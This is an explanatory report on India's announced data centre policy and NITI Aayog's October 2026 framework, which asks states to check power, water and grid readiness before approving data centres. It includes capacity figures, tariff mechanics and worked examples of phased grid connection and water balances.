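# India's planned data centre policy and NITI Aayog's evaluation framework for states, October 2026

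## How India powers, approves and counts its data centres

On 14 October 2026 Jitin Prasada, India's junior minister for information technology, announced that the Union government (the national government, also called the Centre) would introduce a data centre policy, and said it did not want data centres to raise consumers' electricity bills. The same day NITI Aayog, the Union government's policy think tank, released a framework that asks state governments to check power, water and land before they approve data centres. Business Standard reported in *Govt to roll out data centre policy as concerns grow* (2026) that the minister's announcement followed protests by residents against data centres that Amazon plans near Mumbai and Google plans in Visakhapatnam, a port city on the east coast.

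### What a data centre is

A data centre is a secure building, or part of one, full of servers, which are computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. It also has network equipment that connects the servers to the outside world, batteries and diesel generators for when the grid fails, and cooling equipment. Card payments, video calls and questions to chatbots all pass through data centres. The servers and their air conditioning have to run round the clock, according to RBI, India's central bank, so a data centre needs power at night much as it does during the day.

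Operators and officials measure a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) of electric power. Floor area and server counts are of little use to planners because one rack of machines can draw many times as much power as another. *Building India's Data Centres* (Sen, 2025), a study for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank, estimates that processors take half of the power in an AI-intensive centre, cooling a quarter, storage and networking 17%, and power conversion and minor uses the rest. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so by Sen's estimate each megawatt of capacity can run about 700 of them. Small "edge" sites close to their users may need only 50 kilowatts. A hyperscale data centre, the kind that serves a large cloud company, needs 100 MW or more, and Google's Visakhapatnam campus would need 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW).

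Megawatt figures for data centres aren't always comparable. Some counts cover the power that the whole site can draw, while property consultants usually count "MW IT", which The Free Press Journal's *India's Data Centre Capacity More Than Doubles To 387 MW IT* explains as the power a facility can provide for its IT equipment alone. A site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is its total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. Sen puts the PUE of Indian data centres between 1.3 and 1.6, so a centre with 100 MW of IT capacity would take 130 to 160 MW from the grid when full.

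The owner of a data centre building often does not own the computers inside. A colocation company rents out space, power, cooling and security to tenants who bring their own servers. A cloud provider rents out computing on machines it runs itself, and a GPU service does the same with graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. One building can house both colocation and cloud businesses. Oracle, for example, sells cloud services in Hyderabad from rented colocation space, according to Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025*. The Indian market began with colocation for banks, telecom operators and other domestic firms, according to KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026). Cloud and AI companies now drive its growth. NITI Aayog wants states to distinguish colocation from cloud and GPU services when they decide on incentives, according to The Indian Express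 article *Why NITI Aayog wants stricter power, water checks before approving data centres*.

### How much capacity India has, and where

Prasada told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 7 August 2026 that installed capacity had grown from 375 MW in 2020 to about 1,575 MW, according to ETV Bharat's *India Pushes For Greener Data Centres As Capacity Nearly Quadruples* (2026). That is less than 1% of the capacity of India's power stations. In October NITI Aayog put the figure at approximately 1.5 GW, in a statement carried in EdexLive's *NITI Aayog framework demands domestic R&D and varsity tie-ups*. Officials gave different figures at the power-sector conference where Prasada made his announcement. The Union power secretary said 1.6 GW, as Keshari (2026) reported in *Electricity data sharing framework to launch this month*. The head of the Central Electricity Authority (CEA),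 the national body that plans the power system, told a news agency on the sidelines that it was "hardly less than 2 gigawatt", according to The Tribune's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 24–26 GW*.

The starting figure of 375 MW is no more certain. It comes from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's draft *Data Centre Policy 2020* (2020), which attributes it to "various estimates" without naming any. "Fourfold growth since 2020" therefore compares two approximate figures. Capacity has clearly grown, though. Knight Frank's series rises from 296 MW in 2016 to 1.6 GW at the end of 2025.

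Four property consultancies published figures for the first half of 2026. Cushman & Wakefield's appeared in *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (IANS, 2026), JLL's in *Artificial Intelligence-led growth to turn India into 6 GW data centre hub* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Savills' in *India's Data Centre Infrastructure Reaches 1.8 GW with Rising Global Investments* (The Realty Today, 2026) and CBRE's in *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (Prokerala, 2026).

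| Consultancy | Capacity, end of June 2026 | Added since January | Vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield | 1,789 MW | 178 MW | 14.9% |
| Savills | 1.8 GW | 258 MW | – |
| JLL | 1.6 GW | 85 MW | 2.8% |
| CBRE | – | about 130 MW | – |

The firms' totals are fairly close, but Savills found three times as much new capacity as JLL in the same six months, partly because the firms count different things. Cushman & Wakefield covers seven cities. Knight Frank defines live capacity as built IT capacity available to lease, which doesn't fit well with halls that cloud companies build for themselves. Savills counts mainly operator-owned facilities, including some that serve only hyperscale customers, and includes smaller cities such as Lucknow, Patna and Visakhapatnam. A comparison with CBRE suggests that the choice of cities matters. CBRE places 94% of its new supply in Mumbai and Savills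 55%, or roughly 120 and 140 MW, so almost all of the gap between their totals comes from outside Mumbai.

Some of the remaining differences between the estimates arise because they are for different dates. Sen's 1.2 GW, for instance, is for April 2025. But dates do not explain why KPMG's estimate, about 1.9 GW for the financial year that ended in March 2026, is the highest published. KPMG drew partly on research by JLL, whose own count three months later was about 300 MW lower.

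Data centres also usually consume less power than their capacity, since a new hall may stand half empty and a full one seldom runs at its limit. KNN India's *Data Centres Consume 1 GW Power, Demand Seen Rising Over 13 GW* (2025) reports that the Power Ministry told Parliament in December 2025 that data centres were using around 1 GW, and that nobody tracks their consumption centrally or keeps a national database of it. A steady 1 GW comes to 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 0.6% of the electricity India consumed in 2023–24. The ministry now plans a common framework for sharing power data, but the draft leaves participation voluntary. Until somebody meters the sector, the evidence doesn't support an estimate more exact than roughly 1.5 to 1.9 GW, and a difference of 100 MW between two reports means very little.

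Nearly half of the capacity is in and around Mumbai, the country's financial centre and a landing point for undersea internet cables. Knight Frank counted 767 MW in Mumbai at the end of 2025, 192 in Chennai, 175 in the Delhi region, 170 in Bengaluru, 151 in Hyderabad, 145 in Pune and 23 in Kolkata. CBRE put Mumbai's share higher, at 53% of about 1,530 MW in September 2025, according to CIO&Leader's *Mumbai leads India's Data Centre capacity with a 53% share YTD*. The largest new projects are going to places with little or no capacity in these counts. Google's campus in Visakhapatnam would have more than half as much capacity as all of India's existing data centres combined.

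### From the power station to the bill

A generating company usually sells its electricity under a long contract, called a power purchase agreement, to a distribution company, or discom, which supplies the homes, farms and businesses in its area. Companies owned by the Union government hold 23% of India's generating capacity and those owned by state governments hold 22%, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*. Private firms own most of the rest. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power within and between states, and a load dispatch centre in each state balances supply and demand. The discom then lowers the voltage at its substations and delivers the power over local lines. A state with power to spare may still lack the substation or feeder that a large data centre campus needs, as Outlook India's *Why NITI Aayog Wants States to Check Power, Water*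 explains.

Under the Electricity Act of 2003, each state has an electricity commission that examines the discom's costs and sets a tariff for each class of consumer. The commission also regulates the discom's power purchases. In August 2025 the Supreme Court held that a generator and a discom may not change the tariff in their contract without the commission's approval (Mondaq's *Infrastructure, Projects And Energy Newsletter*, 2025). A central commission sets the charges for transmission between states.

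A consumer's bill has two main parts, as The Indian Express sets out:

- **Fixed charges** stay the same however much electricity the consumer uses, and for large consumers they normally depend on the load in the supply contract. They go towards costs that the discom cannot avoid, such as payments to generators for keeping capacity ready, transmission, salaries and upkeep.
- **Energy charges** rise with each kilowatt-hour, which Indian bills call a unit. A site that draws a constant 100 MW uses 100,000 units every hour and 876 million in a year.

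State governments add a tax called electricity duty. When a distribution company (discom) takes on a very large consumer, it has to contract for more generation and may have to build lines and substations. Tariffs eventually include these costs.

Regulators set tariffs so that industry and commerce pay more than their electricity costs to supply, and farmers and households pay less. This transfer is called the cross-subsidy. In a hypothetical case, a discom spends ₹7 on every unit it supplies, and the regulator lets it charge a factory ₹9 and a farmer ₹5. If the two use equal amounts, the discom breaks even. These groups use most of India's electricity, with industry and commerce accounting for about half in 2023–24 and households and farms about 42%. A state government may also pay part of a group's bill from its own budget, which is an ordinary subsidy funded by taxpayers rather than by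 other consumers.

Discoms have accumulated losses of more than ₹6.9 trillion, according to Singh (2025), in *Govt proposes Electricity Bill 2025 for cost-reflective power pricing*. PRS Legislative Research lists tariffs below cost as one of the causes. The Power Ministry's draft amendment of October 2025 would require regulators to set tariffs that reflect costs. In 2007, Parliament dropped the aim of abolishing cross-subsidies but kept the aim of reducing them, according to Mondaq's *Draft Electricity (Amendment) Bill, 2025*.

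A large consumer can also leave the discom's supply through open access, the right to buy power directly from a generator and bring it in over the public network for a fee. In the invented example, a factory that could get power delivered for ₹6 would save ₹3 a unit, and the discom would lose the ₹2 that had kept the farmer's price down. The law therefore lets the regulator impose a cross-subsidy surcharge on open-access consumers. A surcharge of ₹2 would cover the loss and still leave the factory ₹1 a unit better off. Regulators can also levy an additional surcharge for generating capacity that the discom contracted on the consumer's behalf and must still pay for. An exemption from either surcharge saves a great deal of money for a consumer that buys hundreds of megawatts.

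### Which government decides what

The Seventh Schedule of India's Constitution divides the subjects of legislation into a Union List, a State List and a Concurrent List. Parliament and state legislatures can both make laws on concurrent subjects, but if their laws conflict, Parliament's normally prevails.

Electricity is on the Concurrent List. Parliament passed the Electricity Act, and the Union Power Ministry makes national policy. The CEA surveys future demand every five years, as the Act requires (Power Ministry to the Rajya Sabha, 2024), and draws up long-term transmission plans. State governments own most discoms, and state regulators set what consumers pay.

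Land and water supply are on the State List, though Parliament can regulate rivers shared between states. A developer therefore goes to the state for land and to the state or a city for piped water. But the Union water ministry issues the guidelines on groundwater extraction by industry, as Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres* notes. None of the three lists has an entry for the environment as such. Parliament passed the main environmental statute under its power to carry out international agreements. The Union government writes the rules on environmental clearance, and both Union and state authorities apply them.

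Taxes are also divided between the Union government and the states. The Union government levies income tax, and its 2026 budget offered a tax holiday until 2047 to eligible foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres. States control electricity duty and most rates of stamp duty, the tax on property documents, and they waive both to attract projects. The International Bar Association's *Green data centres in India* says that in practice a project often depends as much on how the state handles it as on central law. Knight Frank reports that developers typically need up to 30 separate clearances.

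No single national policy coordinates these powers. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead Union ministry on data centres, circulated a draft policy in 2020. The draft proposed that states set aside land for data centre parks and clear projects through a single window, and that a committee led by MeitY's top civil servant oversee the whole effort. It never became a binding policy, but by February 2026 fifteen states had issued their own data centre policies or used their IT policies for the purpose, according to Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026).

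NITI Aayog advises the Centre and the states but has no part in these approvals. The Union government set it up in 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which had helped decide how much money each state received for its development plans. NITI Aayog has no such say over funding, and it cannot refuse a project as a regulator can. Its Frontier Tech Hub wrote the October framework with the consultancy Deloitte India, after consulting MeitY, the Power Ministry and the department for industry, as Hindustan Times reported in *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability*. States may apply the framework according to their own priorities, and The Tribune's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework* reports that it adds no new layer of regulation.

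## The Union government's position: more data centres without dearer electricity

Prasada announced the policy in New Delhi at a CEA conference on the use of AI in the power sector. He said the government was "rolling out a policy for data centers" because it considered India "a very fertile ground for hyperscaler data centers", according to The Tribune's *Green power generation struggling to keep pace with AI growth*. He also said that data centres in some countries take power that consumers would otherwise use, so consumers pay more, and that "we don't want to get into that". He did not name those countries. According to Business Standard, he also did not explain what the policy would cover or when the government would publish it.

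Prasada said the policy was meant to attract investment. His remark about bills described an outcome that the government hopes to avoid. He did not say that the policy would limit data centres' electricity use, set the price they pay or protect anyone else's bill. Some press accounts present both as aims of the policy. Mint wrote that India was preparing the policy to attract investment while ensuring that demand from data centres does not raise consumers' power costs, and that the policy "is expected to address" the balance between the two. Mint did not attribute this expectation to anyone, and noted that the government had disclosed no details. Keshari, who covered the same conference, wrote only that the government was "working on" a policy, which sounds further from publication than "rolling out". The policy may regulate electricity use, but Prasada's reported remarks do not commit the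 government to that.

### Why the government wants more data centres

Prime Minister Narendra Modi has invited "the whole world's data to reside in India", and his government sees a $200 billion opportunity in data centres. The research firm Rubix Data Sciences puts planned investment at around $90 billion, according to Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026). That is about six times the amount invested between 2020 and 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for roughly three-quarters of the planned investment.

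Some of the computing power goes to Indian users at a subsidised price. Prasada told the Rajya Sabha in March 2026 that the government had lined up about 38,231 GPUs at 14 providers for start-ups, researchers and universities, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity jumps 4-fold since 2020 to 1,500 MW*. Users pay an average of ₹65 an hour, about a third of the global average cost. But the programme is small next to the planned expansion. At Sen's estimate of about 700 H100 chips per megawatt, all these GPUs would need about 55 MW, roughly a twentieth of the capacity of Google's Visakhapatnam campus.

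Officials argue first that data centres are a small load. NITI Aayog member Abhay Karandikar said on the day of Prasada's announcement that they use about 0.5% of India's electricity and could reach 2% over the next decade, according to Webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026). Ghanshyam Prasad, the head of the CEA, made the same argument to The Tribune's news agency, and added that the authority had already included the growth of data centres in its projections and was planning power stations to match. The planning looks less settled than that, because in December 2026 the Power Ministry was still revising its demand projections to account for AI and data centres, as Business Standard's *AI, data centre load to figure in power ministry's revised demand outlook* reported. The ministry had given a parliamentary committee a projection of 13.6 GW of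 data centre load by 2032, but at the October conference its top civil servant spoke of 26 GW over the next six years.

Commerce minister Piyush Goyal said in December 2025 that India is a preferred destination for data centres because it has a national grid, while Europe and the United States do not, according to Bhushan, in *India to Update Data Centre Policies for AI Consumption*. He promised enough power for people, farmers and industry as well as data centres. A single grid helps because a data centre in Mumbai can draw on solar and wind farms several states away. But Goyal overstated the contrast with Europe, where most countries on the continent run their networks as one synchronised system. A national grid also doesn't remove local bottlenecks. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said in April 2025 that the substations needed to connect data centres were an even bigger problem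 than the supply of green power, according to LatestLY's *IT Ministry in Talks with Power Min to Address Datacentre Energy Requirement*.

India has 308 GW of renewable capacity, and Prasad of the CEA expects about 500 GW by 2030 and is aiming for about 800 GW by 2035–36. In a video message to the October conference, power minister Manohar Lal said that non-fossil sources would rise from 55% of generating capacity to 84% by 2037. But these figures measure capacity, and solar farms cannot supply a data centre at night. The CEA's Prasad is confident that storage will fill the gap. Prasada, who was more worried than his colleagues, told the same audience that power generation, "especially green power", was not growing as fast as the coming demand. He also predicted that countries with green power would have an edge in AI, so he sees the shortfall as a threat to investment as well as to the environment.

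### How consumers are supposed to be protected

According to Prasada, electricity prices rose abroad because data centres left too little power for everyone else. If scarcity is the whole problem, the remedy is to build enough power stations. Prasad similarly described his priority as never running short of capacity.

Bills can also rise when power is plentiful, because someone has to pay for the new power stations, lines and substations. Of the Union officials who have spoken on the subject, Krishnan came closest to saying who should pay. He said data centres "can afford to pay premium rates", so they could use somewhat more expensive arrangements, including some gas-fired power, when renewable sources fall short. He also wanted new centres built away from the coast, where the undersea cables land, in places with surplus green power. The Union government has not made either idea a rule.

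The Power Ministry has since opened its own talks, and in August 2026 it was discussing supply with data centre developers, discoms and state transmission companies, according to Financial Express' *Power Ministry draws AI-era grid roadmap*. A senior official listed the subjects: reliable supply, a second grid connection for each site, green power, transmission congestion and grid stability. These mostly concern developers and grid operators, and the list leaves out the cost to other consumers. The talks could still help those consumers indirectly. If the ministry coordinates new data centres with planned transmission, discoms are less likely to rush to build lines for campuses that are delayed or never built.

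The Union government's answer on water is more definite. A senior official told Business Standard in September 2026 that fears for local supplies were based on outdated cooling technology. He said modern centres recirculate their cooling water instead of evaporating it, which cuts daily demand to "near zero", and that the government was working to have all new centres use such systems. He did not mention a law or order requiring this. He also said that centres in Visakhapatnam would mostly use industrial wastewater, treated sewage or desalinated seawater. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that the city's data centres would be allocated all their industrial water from the Godavari and Polavaram diversions, which carry river water.

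### The 2020 draft

The Ministry of Electronics & Information Technology (MeitY) has been trying to write a national data centre policy since November 2020, when it thought India had too few data centres. Its draft from that month lists the obstacles to growth, including slow approvals, expensive credit and the "high cost of power" that data centres themselves faced. MeitY also had a smaller industry in mind than today's ministers do, expecting investment opportunities of $4.9 billion by 2025. It justified local data centres partly by a proposed data protection law that would have kept some Indian data in the country.

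Nearly all of the draft's many provisions on electricity are meant to get data centres more of it on better terms. MeitY wanted ready-made data centre parks with land, network links, approvals and "power availability at low rates" already in place. It proposed to help parks build their own power stations. A steering group from MeitY, the Power Ministry and the states would work out how to secure the supply. MeitY also planned to encourage solar and wind power and energy efficiency, but it set no numerical target for either.

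MeitY's proposal for an "effective open access system" for data centres could have raised other customers' bills. The draft does not mention the surcharges that replace a departing customer's share of the cross-subsidy. If a state had waived them to make open access attractive, the discom would have had to recover the loss from its remaining customers or from the state budget.

The draft mentions water only in a list of things that a data centre park should have, alongside road connections. MeitY set no limit on how much water a park could use and didn't specify a source. The draft doesn't address other consumers' electricity bills. These omissions were perhaps understandable in 2020, since the whole industry was smaller than some single campuses that companies plan today.

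The government later adopted one of the main proposals in part. It gave "infrastructure status" to data centres of 5 MW or more, according to Telecomlive's *MeitY jumpstarts talks on data centre policy to boost capacity*. The status puts them in the same category as railways, roads and power stations, so their owners can borrow for longer and on easier terms. The four special economic zones that MeitY had proposed for data centres were still under discussion five years later.

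MeitY had cited projections that capacity would triple by 2025, to about 1,125 MW, and had said that its policy would speed up this growth. Sen's estimate for April 2025 is 1,200 MW. Easier credit and the states' own incentives may have contributed, but India reached the projected capacity without a national policy, so it is hard to argue that the industry needs one to grow. The matters that the 2020 draft left out are stronger reasons for a national policy.

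### The 2025 draft

MeitY reopened the subject in 2025. Its secretary chaired a consultation on 5 August with industry associations, developers, cloud companies and government departments, according to Digital India's *Industry Consultation Meeting of National Data Centre Policy 2025*. The official notice mentions no consumer groups or residents of places with large projects. Telecomlive reported that one official thought the 2020 text was "comprehensive" and only needed updating. His reasons for reviving it included the growth of AI and the need to plan centrally for rising power consumption and coordinate with the states.

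A new draft was circulating among companies by mid-September. Aryan's *Govt proposes tax exemption of up to 20 years* (2025) reports that the draft's main offer was to exempt developers from tax for up to 20 years if they met targets for new capacity, PUE and jobs. MeitY would also ask the Finance Ministry to let developers deduct the goods and services tax they pay on construction, cooling and electrical equipment from the tax they collect from customers. Indian Infrastructure's *Draft National Data Centre Policy offers 20-year tax exemption to spur investments* (2025) adds that MeitY wanted to bring the states' differing rules under one national framework, with single-window clearance and special zones in smaller cities as well as the metros.

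The PUE target is the nearest thing in the draft to a limit on electricity use, but it is weak because it does not restrict how many computers a developer installs. A developer with 100 MW of computers that cut its PUE from 1.6 to 1.3 would reduce its draw from 160 MW to 130 MW. If it then installed another 100 MW of computers to meet its capacity target, it would draw 260 MW and still qualify under both targets. The jobs target at least addresses part of a common complaint, which Krishnan had acknowledged a few months earlier, that data centres "guzzle a lot of power" and employ few people.

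Foreign companies that operate at least 100 MW of capacity, or lease that much from Indian firms, would receive "permanent establishment status". This is an odd incentive, because companies usually try to avoid having a permanent establishment, meaning a fixed place of business, in India. Under most tax treaties, a foreign company pays Indian tax on its business profits only if it has one. MeitY may have wanted to give companies certainty about how much of their profit India would tax, but it left the details to later guidelines.

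The draft would have MeitY coordinate on power supply with the Power Ministry, the CEA and the company that plans interstate transmission lines. An official told Aryan that MeitY had also proposed small nuclear reactors near data centre parks and uniform guidelines on using and storing renewable energy. Neither press account of the draft mentions a rule on water or on other consumers' bills.

| | 2020 draft | 2025 draft, as the press described it | Prasada, October 2026 |
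|---|---|---|---|
| Power for data centres | Low rates, uninterrupted supply, direct purchase from generators | Coordination with power agencies; PUE target as a condition of tax relief | Generation, especially green, is growing too slowly |
| Water | One of the amenities of a park | No rule reported | Not in his reported remarks |
| Other consumers' bills | Nothing | No rule reported | Should not rise because of data centres |

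Protecting consumers is therefore a new aim. Neither draft contains a measure that the government could carry over to achieve it, as far as is known about the 2025 draft.

### The tax holiday until 2047

While the data centre policy was pending, the Union government offered a large incentive in the Budget for 2026–27, the tax holiday until 2047. According to EY's *India's data centers need policy coherence as much as capacity*, it is for eligible foreign cloud providers that use data centres in India for their global operations. Business Standard's September article dates the measure to the previous year's Budget and describes it as a tax break for companies "setting up data centres". EY's account is narrower and fits Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman's Budget speech of February 2026.

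The tax holiday is for the foreign company that sells the cloud service. An Indian firm that builds and runs the data centre still pays tax on its own profits, and gains only if the holiday brings it more customers. Sitharaman's condition for sales within India is that the foreign company must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits India can tax. If the foreign company buys its data centre services from an Indian affiliate, the two could set an artificially low price and leave hardly any profit in India. She therefore proposed that tax officials accept the price if it gives the affiliate a margin of 15% on its costs.

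Suppose an American company stores a German customer's files in Visakhapatnam. Without the tax holiday, Indian tax officials might argue that the servers give the company a permanent establishment in India and claim tax on part of what the customer pays. The holiday removes that risk for about two decades. It also fits Modi's invitation to the world to keep its data in India, because it rewards companies for serving foreign customers from there.

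The conditions in Sitharaman's speech concern tax. They do not require companies to use clean power, save water or pay for grid upgrades, or to meet the efficiency and jobs targets that MeitY had attached to its own proposed exemption five months earlier. The two measures would benefit different companies, so the policy could still impose such targets on developers. But the Union government has already given the foreign cloud companies much of what might have persuaded them to accept further conditions.

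### Where the policy stood in December 2026

By early December the government had apparently published neither a draft of the new policy nor a date for one. Since Prasada's announcement, it seems to have given Parliament no answer about the policy's contents, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister and Prasada's senior, seems to have made no statement on it. It isn't clear whether MeitY is revising the 2025 draft or starting again. EY reported after the February Budget that the ministry had "re-initiated" consultations, but this may well refer to the August 2025 round. The Power Ministry, not MeitY, held the supply talks reported in August 2026.

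MeitY is also preparing a national certification scheme for data centres, over the objections of operators who already follow global standards, according to Outlook Business' *Government to Press Ahead with India-Specific Data-Centre Certification Despite Industry Pushback*. EY would like the national policy to set a simpler requirement that data centres regularly report their energy and water use, as large ones must in the European Union. These reports would give India the national consumption figures it lacks.

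Members of Parliament will have little time to press for details. The winter session, the shortest since 2014, runs from 21 to 30 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliament's shortest winter session since 2014 draws criticism from Opposition leaders* (2026). One opposition member complained that ministers answer only five or six questions aloud each day in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, though they answer others in writing.

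MeitY can publish a policy without Parliament's approval. A 20-year income tax exemption would need a change in the law, which the Finance Ministry would normally propose in the February Budget. Neither ministry controls electricity tariffs.

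## NITI Aayog's position: check power, water and land before approving

The *Data Centre Evaluation Framework to Help States Plan for Sustainable Growth* is a guide for state officials deciding on a company's proposal. NITI Aayog's main advice is to count only the power, water and infrastructure that exist or will exist by the time each part of a campus opens. It is more concerned with the substation and river basin that would supply a particular site than with national generating capacity, which Union ministers tend to cite in response to worries about data centres.

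### Who wrote it

NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub released the framework. The unit's job is to anticipate "mega technology shifts" and help states and Union departments prepare for them, according to NITI Aayog's web page *Frontier Tech Hub*, which lists Debjani Ghosh as chief architect.

Press accounts differ on who wrote NITI Aayog's document. *India's Data Centre Boom* (Gupta, 2026) credits the Power Ministry, MeitY, the Union department for industry and Monitor Deloitte, Deloitte's strategy arm. But it also quotes NITI Aayog's announcement, which says the Hub only consulted the ministries. Hindustan Times reports the same. NITI Aayog should know who wrote its own document, so the ministries probably commented on a draft by the Hub and Deloitte.

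The difference matters because MeitY is responsible for the national policy that Prasada announced the same day. The framework would be a good guide to that policy if MeitY had written it, but commenting on another body's draft does not commit the ministry to its contents. The Hub also consulted industry, but no account mentions it consulting residents, farmers or electricity consumers.

The Hub and Deloitte had previously worked together on how to attract data centres. They held a workshop for ten states in May 2025, with officials from the finance, power and renewable energy ministries, according to Fiinews (2025). There they launched a blueprint for AI infrastructure investment, which Deloitte published as *Attracting AI Data Centre Infrastructure Investment in India*. The 2026 framework still aims to attract data centres. NITI Aayog wants states to treat them as "strategic infrastructure",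 according to Rediff's *Why NITI Aayog Wants Data Centres Treated As Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), and its chief executive, Anurag Jain, welcomed states' work on policies to attract them.

The think tank CEEW found that only five of the 15 states with data centre policies had explicitly included sustainability provisions. According to *Let's welcome data centres—but on the right terms*, an October 2026 opinion column by Nageswaran and Poojari, NITI Aayog cited Virginia, Dublin, Amsterdam, Johor and Bangkok as places where data centres had outgrown the grid and the supply of water and land.

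The five pillars of NITI Aayog's framework cover power, water, site selection, a project's value to the state, and how the state handles approvals and monitoring.

### Power: no extra load before the grid is ready

Before a state approves a project, the Hub wants the developer, the discom and the state transmission utility, which runs the high-voltage lines within the state, to write a joint Power Readiness and Ramp-up Plan. The plan would set out how much power the whole campus will eventually need, including later extensions, and how much the grid can deliver year by year. It would also list the necessary grid upgrades, with a delivery date, funding source and responsible agency for each, according to The Indian Express and Outlook India.

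The plan would rest on engineering studies of the local network, from 33 kV feeders up to 400 kV substations. Gupta says engineers would check how heavily the transformers are loaded, how much more current the equipment can carry before it overheats, whether the voltage stays steady, and whether the network would cope if a component failed. For example, a substation with two 100 MW transformers can normally carry 200 MW but only 100 MW if one fails, so a cautious engineer would not promise the full 200 MW to a customer that needs uninterrupted supply.

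The state would then approve additional load only once the upgrades were in service and the developer had met agreed technical and payment milestones. This would protect neighbouring electricity users from an overloaded substation. The payment milestones would also reduce the risk that a utility builds upgrades for a campus that is never built.

The Hub divides the cost of upgrades according to who needs them. Developers would pay for works that only their project uses, such as a private line from the substation. Everyone who benefits from shared works would pay in proportion to their load. Utilities would have to separate upgrades needed for data centres from ordinary network growth, which could be disputed. For example, a discom that planned to replace an old transformer in five years, but replaces it now with a larger one because of a data centre, can present the cost either way. Press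 accounts of this rule mention only grid works, not the new generation that a discom may have to contract for.

Data centres that need more than 20 MW would have to be ready for automated demand response, with equipment that lets the state load dispatch centre monitor their consumption and signal them to reduce it when supply is short. A data centre could respond by postponing work that isn't urgent, such as training an AI model, or by temporarily running on its batteries. This threshold would cover every hyperscale campus. The Indian Express calls the requirement mandatory, whereas Hindustan Times and Outlook India call it a recommendation, subject to applicable grid codes. These descriptions may well mean the same thing, since the Hub is recommending a condition that states would impose on developers.

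Being ready to cut consumption is a modest obligation. None of the accounts specifies how much a data centre must be able to cut, for how long or for what payment. A data centre could also respond by starting its diesel generators, which would help the grid but pollute the air nearby. The Hub wants operators to phase down diesel in favour of batteries, green hydrogen and biofuels, while keeping enough backup to run through a power cut.

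Operators would also report their PUE, their greenhouse gas emissions and their carbon usage effectiveness, which is the carbon dioxide emitted for each kilowatt-hour the computers use.

### A 200 MW campus with 80 MW available

Suppose a developer proposes a campus that will draw 200 MW when full. The nearest substation can spare 80 MW now and will be able to spare 200 MW after an upgrade, which the transmission utility expects to finish in three years.

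The developer and the utilities would put all of this in their joint plan. The state could then approve the campus as a 200 MW project but allow it to draw only 80 MW at first, enough for about 57 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.4. The demand response equipment would go in at this stage, because 80 MW is already well above the 20 MW threshold. If the developer finished more halls in the second year, they would stand empty. If the upgrade took five years instead of three, the campus would stay at 80 MW until then. Once the new transformers were working and the developer had paid its share, the state would raise the limit to 200 MW, enough for about 143 MW of computers.

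States can probably approve a project before the full 200 MW is available, since a year-by-year plan would have little point if they had to wait for the last year before approving anything. But the Indian Express writes that developers should demonstrate that the grid can support their proposed capacity before they receive approval, and a cautious official might take this to mean that the full 200 MW must be available first.

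Suppose the upgrade costs ₹150 crore (₹1.5 billion) and adds 150 MW to the substation, with 120 MW going to the campus and 30 MW to new homes and shops. The developer would pay four-fifths, or ₹120 crore, and the discom's other customers would eventually pay the remaining ₹30 crore. If the campus also needed a private line costing ₹40 crore, the developer would pay for all of it.

Now suppose the developer doesn't want to wait. It asks to run the campus at 120 MW from the first year, and plans to build a solar plant with batteries next to it, which it says will supply a steady 40 MW. Under the Hub's rule, the state would refuse. It would record the campus's net draw from the grid at each stage, subtracting renewable power and batteries only once they are approved, commissioned, connected and metered. Because the solar plant hasn't been built, the campus would need all 120 MW from a substation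 that can supply 80 MW.

| Situation | Substation can supply | Solar and batteries count for | Campus may run at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with the solar plant unbuilt | 80 MW | 0 | 80 MW |
| Solar plant working, upgrade unfinished | 80 MW | 40 MW | 120 MW |
| Upgrade finished, solar plant never built | 200 MW | 0 | 200 MW |
| Upgrade finished, solar plant working | 200 MW | 40 MW | 200 MW, with 160 MW from the grid |

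To supply a steady 40 MW, the developer would need roughly 200 MW of solar panels, covering some 800 acres, because panels in India produce about a fifth of their rated output averaged over day and night. The batteries would have to power the campus for about 16 hours without useful sun, which means storing 640 megawatt-hours before losses, and they would still run out during a week of monsoon cloud. A state that accepted the full 40 MW would therefore want to know what the campus will switch off, or which generators it will start, when solar and battery power fall short.

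The plant also has to be in the right place. If the developer bought the same solar power from a farm in another district, its emissions might fall, but the electricity would still have to pass through the overloaded substation. The Hub's four conditions establish that a plant is real, but state engineers would still have to work out whether it relieves the part of the grid that is short of capacity.

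### Water: a balance for the next 20 to 30 years

The Hub asks states to prepare a "20-30 year seasonal catchment water balance". A catchment is the area that drains into a particular river or lake. Officials would add up the surface water, groundwater, municipal supply and treated wastewater available there in each season, then subtract what other users, particularly farmers, need.

An annual average can hide a seasonal water shortage. Most of India's rain falls in a few monsoon months, while a data centre that cools by evaporation needs the most water in the hottest weeks before the monsoon. The Hub therefore wants states to assess cooling under peak-summer conditions. It also wants them to judge a centre's water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres it uses on site for each kilowatt-hour its computers use, against the local climate, the water source and the type of cooling.

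A data centre's allocation "should not reduce dependable supply for existing users", according to the text quoted in *States must assess resource needs before approving data centres* (Raj, 2026). Dependable supply is roughly what a source can deliver even in a poor year. If a town's sources can deliver 100 million litres a day (MLD) in a dry May, and households, farms and factories already take 95, a campus that wants 8 MLD could have at most 5 from those sources and would need to get the other 3 elsewhere, such as from treated sewage. If the town will need all 100 MLD in ten years, the campus shouldn't count on the 5 beyond then.

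Treated wastewater would count only when the developer has a contract for it, the pipe is connected and the water is available for the stage that is about to open. This is the same rule as for solar plants, and it would prevent approvals based on a sewage treatment works that a city only hopes to build.

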